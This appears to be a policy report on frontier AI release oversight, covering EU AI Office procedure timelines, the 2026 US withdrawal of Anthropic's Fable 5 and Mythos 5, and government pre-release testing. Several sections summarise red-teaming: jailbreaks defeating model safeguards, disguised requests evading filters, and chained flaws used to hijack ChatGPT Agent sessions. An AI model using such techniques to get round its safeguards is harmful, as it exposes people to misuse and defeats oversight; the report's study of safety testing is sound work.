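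| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office checks the report and talks to the developer | 7 | Assumed |
| AI Office prepares an information request | 3 | Assumed |
| Developer replies | 14 | Assumed; the Commission sets the deadline |
| AI Office finds the answers insufficient | 10 | Assumed |
| AI Office consults the Board | 7 | Assumed |
| Commission demands access and the developer provides it | 7 | Assumed; the Commission sets the deadline |
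| AI Office evaluates the model | 28 | The Code of Practice's 20 business days |
| Developer responds to the proposed restriction | 14 | Ten working days under EU product law |
| Developer restricts the model | 3 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **93** | |

The restriction would take effect on 16 June. The ten working days come from the procedural rights that Springlex lists for providers by reference to a general EU product safety law. That law allows an exception to the waiting period in urgent cases. If the developer refused to restrict the model, the Commission could fine the developer, but only after sending it preliminary findings and giving it at least another 21 days to reply.

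The example is probably optimistic, because it allows 24 days for the developer to reply and the AI Office to assess the reply. In the OpenAI and Anthropic case, that stage had taken about 58 days by 6 December and wasn't finished. With a stage that long, the total would be at least 127 days.

The AI Office could save 27 days by treating the break-in as a systemic risk, which would let it skip the information request. The restriction would then start after 66 days, on 20 May. In an emergency, the Commission could order interim measures. If it took a week to check the report, a week to prepare the decision and three days to get the developer to comply, the restriction would start on 1 April, provided the order survived a legal challenge.

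The FRONTIER Act could be quicker still. With a week to check the report, three days for the developer to fix the problem and one day to comply, a provisional order could take effect after 11 days, on 26 March. But the Secretary would have to conclude that the model presented a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a single break-in at a hospital wouldn't be enough on its own.

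The full EU procedure takes longer than the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so by the time the Commission restricted a model, the developer might already be selling its successor. The Commission could save a week or two by agreeing on technical access with the main developers in advance and asking the Board to answer urgent consultations within a day. It would still need several weeks to evaluate the model properly, and people could keep downloading an open-weight model meanwhile.

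## The United States in 2026, from voluntary testing to forced withdrawal

By the summer of 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the federal government a say in when developers release frontier models. But in June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models off the market and got OpenAI to delay the public release of another.

The sequence started when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. By early May the White House was briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Senator Warner's bill proposed nearly the same arrangement in July.

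Srivastava reported for Reuters that an early plan would have let companies share advanced models with the government up to 90 days before public launch. Infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be then delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June set a maximum of 30 days.

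The change from 90 days to 30 shortens the government's access before public launch only if the developer skips the partner stage or keeps it under 60 days, because the two periods end at different events. The early plan's 90 days would have ended at the public launch, while the signed order's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". If a developer gave a model to partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 July, the government could have had it from 2 April under the early plan and from 1 April under the signed order.

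### The text of Executive Order 14409

The testing provisions of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) are about hacking. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking presumably wouldn't count.

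Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas it can calculate for itself whether it has passed the EU's compute threshold. The framework lets it ask while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get it. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which is wrong when partners get the model before the public does. The order sets no minimum period and doesn't specify whether access means an ordinary interface or the weights.

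The government also helps choose the partners. Early access is partly meant to give defenders a head start, and the order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. It also directs agencies to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A testing window could be useful even if the testers learned nothing new, as long as software companies used the time to patch flaws.

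The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that storing sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

The most disputed clause is the disclaimer that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer governs only how that section of the order is read. It doesn't forbid an agency from restricting a model under another law, and a later section expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into the voluntary framework couldn't sue the government for violating the order.

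The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cited an export statute, and both Anthropic models were offline that night.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

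Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. No law required the company to give this notice or access.

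On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

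The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

The letter still allowed American citizens in the United States to use the models, but in practice it was a recall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Commerce had no statute for suspending an AI model, so it used an export control statute and relied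 on its side effect of forcing the models offline.

### What each side said

David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said that a credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, that the government imposed the controls reluctantly, and that it wanted Fable back on general release as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the controls a last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" and a loss of trust. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

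Other officials gave broader reasons. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's own systems were well enough defended. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the formal ground was a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not a phone call.

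Each of these reasons implied a different remedy. If the problem was one jailbreak, Anthropic could train a better filter. If federal networks needed hardening, changing the filters would not help. If the problem was trust, more meetings in Washington might have been enough. The letter Anthropic received named no specific concern, so the company had to work out which reason mattered while its models were offline.

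Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same material, eight of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

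Anthropic seems to have had the better argument about the jailbreak itself. The company ran the comparison and had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders with access to the same models could easily have contradicted it. The government's broader reason is stronger. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so its safety depended on the filters, and a small failure in the first three days was some evidence that a larger one might follow. That would have justified more testing. Whether it justified a worldwide shutdown depends on how much risk the government was willing to accept, which it never stated.

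### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes weren't good enough, according to the US official, and the company made more. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the government was relying more on who the users were than on the safeguards.

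Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Its new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That may be consistent with the agency's rejection of the first fixes, since strong safeguards can still fall short of an unpublished standard.

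The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them, and supply computing power. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of joint testing, but the company made the new ones on the day the controls ended, with a stock market listing ahead. As Bove notes, the risk that the government might switch off the company's models again could have hurt that listing.

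### Was it ordinary export law?

The Commerce Department uses "is-informed" letters to tell individual companies, privately, that they now need a licence for certain exports. It has sent them fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

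Commerce also, for the first time, treated the model itself as a controlled item, where an earlier rule had covered only weights, and treated using the model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the same bureau said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau didn't already have it.

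The case depends partly on the meaning of "release". Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it is released to that person. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt about the government's most likely reply, which is that a rival could ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The rules already exclude machine-readable object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The government has a stronger argument about Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly.

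The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict users from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. That supports a control aimed at those countries, but it's hard to see how it supports restricting ordinary users from countries such as Canada.

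### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. Its source said the model had "Mythos-like" ability. According to a source, Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June because Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

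OpenAI complied on 26 June, saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed clearance before they could start. The company called the arrangement voluntary but didn't want it to become the "long-term default". It said the model had stayed below the highest risk level in its safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

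More CAISI tests and meetings followed, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The company released the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed the description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
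|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Export-control letter | Request |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June, then approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group of cleared partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Official position | Licence required for foreign nationals | No permission required |

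The official was right about the law, since nothing prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch that day and dropped it at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reportedly declined a request to withdraw its models and was forced to withdraw them the same evening.

### The unpublished framework

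The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials presented it to more than ten companies behind closed doors. The framework may not have been final, because the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

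One detail that did become public is that the framework would exempt open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported. If the aim is to find dangers while someone can still act on them, open models need testing before release more than closed ones do. The government can have a closed model switched off in an evening, as it had just shown, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The exemption is easier to defend as a judgement about what a voluntary scheme can achieve, since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models and would be unlikely to give them to the NSA before release.

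Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to assess models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They also called for public rules made with Congress. Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The White House had also split responsibility among the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and Lutnick, with no single official in charge.

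The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, when Conner asked whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question mattered to Britain because the administration had reportedly asked American developers that autumn not to give UK AISI new models before release, and then reversed the request. The order's wording could still give American agencies earlier access. If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before the institute sees it. A developer that wanted to launch soon afterwards might leave the British testers only a few days. Nobody outside the scheme can check whether the framework treats the institute this way. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was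 still refusing.

The administration's later steps dealt with how companies supervise themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary pact on independent audits and internal controls at the end of September. On 3 December the White House gave the six until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the pact doesn't settle when the government may hold a model back.

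### Licensing or cooperation?

Conner makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the government decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and has punished a company that refused. People with quite different politics agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was setting up involuntary preapproval from the start, and that the events of June confirmed it.

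The administration's defenders can point out that OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. The government acted against Anthropic because of a specific report about one model, and relented in under three weeks. An official said that other models on the market weren't a threat because they fell short of Mythos. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same.

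Kessler's testimony is the strongest evidence against them. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). The pathway is optional on paper, but companies would be foolish to treat it that way when the official who controls export licences tells Congress that he can act against those that decline it.

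For a model as capable as Mythos, "licensing in practice" fairly describes June and early July. A developer could lawfully release without consent, but it had good reason to expect the government to undo the release within days. The description is less certain for the period since August, because nobody outside the framework knows which models it covers or whether any developer has declined to take part. If even one company had refused without consequences, Conner's case would be considerably weaker.

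The administration could settle the matter by publishing the framework. Until it does, people will reasonably suspect the worst. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election. There is no sign that this has happened, but the public might not find out if it did, because the framework is secret.

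### What a statute would have changed

Anthropic had no published standard to test Fable 5 against. In its June statement, it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the episode, it proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, so a legislature shouldn't simply copy it. But regulators need some agreed measure of severity to treat two companies with the same flaw alike.

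There was no deadline either. Commerce could have kept the controls in place for a year, and OpenAI could only hope its preview would last only a couple of weeks.

The chances of an appeal were poor. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need the formal sign-off that export licences need from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the decision got less internal review than an ordinary licence application. The only lawsuit Mayer Brown mentions came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Whether the letter was lawful matters for the next case, but a company that has its product back on the market and needs the government's goodwill has little reason to challenge it.

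Members of Congress raised different complaints. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked Commerce what principled distinctions it was drawing between models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

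The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have addressed many of these complaints, though it might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. A provisional order could have lasted up to 45 days, while Anthropic negotiated the model's return in 19. The bill would have helped more on the afternoon of 12 June, because Lutnick would have had to identify a risk that met its definition of catastrophic, and Amazon's report alone would hardly have been enough. He would also normally have had to let Anthropic try to fix the problem first.

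## What voluntary testing by governments has found

Long before the dispute over Fable 5, developers let government testers try unreleased models by agreement. These tests are the best evidence on what a compulsory testing window might achieve, but they are a biased sample. Developers chose which models to submit and on what terms, and wrote much of the public account of the tests themselves.

### What developers promised

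The first promise of voluntary testing came in May 2023, when British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three agreed to let British officials test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced this as "early or priority access" while his staff were still working out what that meant.

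British officials first asked for the models' weights, TIME reports. The companies refused, partly because giving weights to one government would invite demands from others. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. But a developer that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs. In return, the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. To judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked about a harmless virus that takes the same skills to make.

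It is less clear what companies promised that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official statement on testing, records that the governments and companies present wanted models tested before and after release and had a "shared ambition" to work together. It contains no promise by any company to submit a model, yet ministers told the UK Parliament that companies had made "commitments" to allow testing before release.

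By May 2024 critics were complaining that the access hadn't come. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give UK AISI early access to their latest models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the committee wrote that missing access would, "if true", undermine UK AISI's mission.

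The AI Security Institute described "real engagement" from leading companies. It had tested 16 models by January 2025, but TIME could confirm only that at least three were tested before public launch. TIME was the first to report one of those three tests, of Google's Gemini Ultra. Two of TIME's sources said the testers found no significant new risks.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That autumn, the institute and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before release and published summaries a few weeks later.

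The institutes gave the models quiz questions and practical tasks, then ran the same tests on older models for comparison. The scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
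| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes found nothing alarming in either model. On the American hacking test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including three involving cryptography that no other model had solved. The best older model solved 14. But o1 did worse than an older model on the British hacking test, so the two governments could have formed opposite impressions of it.

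Scores for the same models also changed between the two reports. The upgraded Claude scored 57 per cent at improving machine-learning models in the first report, but none of the comparison models in the second, which included Claude, scored above 49 per cent. On the British hacking test, none of those comparison models had scored above 36 per cent in the first report, but one reached 46 per cent in the second. The testers had probably changed the tasks or the software through which the models worked. A law that set a pass mark on tests like these would also have to keep the set-up constant, or a model that passed in November could fail in December without having changed.

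OpenAI had also supplied a version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around the faults, but NIST warned that a version better at using tools might score higher and made no claims about other versions. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version and the public gets another. There is no sign that OpenAI did this deliberately, but the published scores may understate the capabilities of the version customers got.

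American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and British testers also got past them routinely. Anthropic knew this before launch, and NIST's summary describes no change in response. NIST added that other AI systems had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Releasing the model was defensible in 2024 because it scored well below human experts on most of the American biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when testers gave it specialist software.

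UK AISI withheld its own biology results for both models.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

By 2025 UK AISI had much better access and was getting more results from it. That May it began trying to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can browse the web and act in a user's accounts. The work continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers got prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also have individual protections switched off and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

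The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters, and then the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. An attack that worked universally now required sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

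OpenAI does not say when it made each fix. The rounds of testing began well before both launches and continued through them, so some fixes probably came before release and others after. The testers also had advantages that a criminal would lack, including immunity from account bans. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

CAISI's main success with OpenAI came after launch. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the system was built, but they attacked the released product and found two flaws there that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI writes that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to combine them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI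 fixed the problem within one business day. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers were the ones who first thought the flaws were useless. If so, the case for outside testers is even stronger, but OpenAI's own account is the more direct source.

This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about timing. Testers found the flaws only after release, when users were already exposed, and a testing window that closed on launch day would have missed them. But if the testers hadn't studied the system beforehand, they might have found the flaws more slowly or not at all.

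Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could try models with none, some or all of the protections, and could see the filters' scores as they worked. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. After one attack, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because patching a single example would have left similar attacks open. Anthropic reports that testers found weaknesses both before and after launch, but doesn't specify which were found when.

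Governments have also helped build safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons and then deployed it on Claude. A private company can't easily acquire that agency's knowledge, so developers would probably miss this kind of help most if cooperation ended.

Most of this evidence comes from two company announcements published on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute and NIST both directed readers to them, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", so there is little reason to doubt the fixes. But readers can't tell how many attacks still worked at launch, or whether the testers recommended anything the companies refused to do. Neither announcement mentions a delayed release. Both governments had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026, but Amazon's researchers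 found a way past them within days.

### The agreements of May 2026

Until the spring of 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May. Axios noted that this came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance for new models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

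NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is of limited use because the announcement doesn't break it down or give any results. The count includes tests of unreleased models, but the agreements also cover tests after release. The total shows that CAISI can handle a substantial workload, which matters to anyone who doubts that a mandate is feasible, but there is no figure for how often a test changed a release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that people should judge CAISI by how often its tests change releases.

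Companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI has no power to demand a model or delay its release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI also isn't especially stable. The White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

### Missing, late and unpublished tests

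The clearest failure of voluntary testing in Britain involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model publicly on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and at first published no safety report. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested it, Google's spokesperson didn't answer. Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it.

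Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), cites pledges that Google made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some were loose, such as the promise to involve independent testers "as appropriate", but Google also promised to disclose how, if at all, governments took part in its testing. Google's months of silence on that question are hard to reconcile with this pledge.

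American testers had a much larger gap. The Next Web reports that before the May 2026 agreements, the US government had done no pre-release reviews of models from Google, Microsoft or xAI. So when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the public had no government test to rely on. Fortune (2025) found that xAI had not published a safety report either and had only claimed to have run its own evaluations. xAI had attended the Bletchley Park session on testing, and its owner, Elon Musk, often warns about the dangers of AI.

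Cooperative developers can also leave testers short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI got less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the model in the same month that it publicly praised sustained collaboration with government testers.

Nobody outside government can make a complete list of such cases, because ministers won't provide one. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The MP assumed that Google had provided Gemini 3 before release, which would be a clear improvement on its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, citing commercial and security concerns (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

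It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak or a detailed biology result secret, but much less sense to hide whether a test took place. If the government hides which companies refused testing, those companies face no consequences, and a voluntary system has few ways to discourage refusal besides disclosing it.

### Would a legal duty damage cooperation?

One argument against mandatory testing is that a statute could hardly specify in advance everything that made the 2025 tests productive. OpenAI gave UK AISI custom versions of its systems and held frequent meetings with its technical staff, and Anthropic shared a list of its known vulnerabilities. Companies may also speak more freely to a partner than to a regulator that could use the same information to fine them or block a release. If a law made their lawyers more cautious, governments might test more models but learn less about each one.

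OpenAI also writes that continuing collaboration can achieve more than one-off tests before release can. That is a good reason to keep testing over time, but not to keep testing voluntary, since a law could also require continuing access. OpenAI itself proposed compulsory CAISI evaluations in 2026, which suggests it doesn't expect a legal duty to ruin the relationship. Anthropic promised government testers more help on the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, but a company that fears another shutdown may still share less than a willing partner would.

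The strongest argument against a mandate is that it could make developers less candid. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring testers from passing a developer's confidential documents to enforcement officials, except where there is a serious and immediate danger. Without such a rule, a developer would have good reason to stop writing down its weaknesses.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that voluntary testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with developers, and that such relationships were hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. TIME suggests that a law requiring companies to share information might make the institute less dependent on their goodwill.

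Supporters of a mandate also argue that companies cooperate only while it suits them. The Next Web describes the American agreements as a way for companies to ward off regulation, by offering access so that legislators won't demand more. SecureWorld quotes a security executive, Ronald Lewis, who thinks that taking part also helps companies sell security products. If supporters of a mandate are right, companies will offer less access once the threat of a law recedes or a test puts an important launch at risk.

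So far the record supports only part of that prediction. In Britain the threat of a law has receded. After the 2024 election the government planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, according to the law firm Wiggin, but by December 2026 it opposed making tests compulsory. Yet UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a year later it was still getting the newest ones. Cooperation has lasted longer than critics expected in 2024. This may be partly because the threat moved to Washington, where three companies signed agreements just as officials were discussing pre-clearance.

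The Ada Lovelace Institute went further in 2024 and called evaluations meaningless unless a regulator can block a dangerous release. The tests of 2025 contradict that, because OpenAI and Anthropic fixed serious weaknesses even though no government could have stopped them from launching. But both companies had commercial reasons to make these fixes. A better filter protects customers and the company's reputation, and neither company had to give up a launch date to install one. The published tests of 2024 and 2025 include no case in which government testers wanted a release stopped and the developer had to decide whether to comply. The closest case is OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, but that request came from the White House.

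Voluntary testing provides decent evidence that developers will fix the problems it finds when the fixes are inexpensive, but almost no evidence that they will make expensive ones. It also depends on governments as much as on companies, as the US government's reported request to withhold new models from UK AISI showed.

A legal duty of access would work best against the most obvious failures, such as when testers get a model only after launch or never get it. In the meantime, governments could publish the date their testers got access to each major model and the date it was released. This would not help attackers, and it would meet most of what the Commons committee asked for in 2024.

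## How much time an evaluation needs

UK AISI spent about three months attacking the safeguards around ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law that creates a testing window has to set its length, and running the tests takes up only part of that time.

METR's published log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how METR spent the time. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and the next day sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide information. The most important answers came back on 10 November. By then METR had a second checkpoint, which OpenAI confirmed on 11 November was the final one. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR describes this as a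 two-week evaluation, but it collected its main results after the bug notice, when more than half of that time had passed.

### What fills a window

The table gives a plausible schedule for a thorough test of one new model by a team that already has its tools and agreements in place. Only a few of these steps have published durations, so most of the figures are estimates.

| Step | Working days | When it runs | Basis |
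|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up secure access | 2 | Days 1–2 | METR had two kinds of access by its second day |
| Adapting existing tests | 3 | Days 3–5 | Estimate |
| Elicitation | 5 | Days 6–10 | Estimate, probably low |
| Running long tasks | 5 | Days 11–15 | Estimate |
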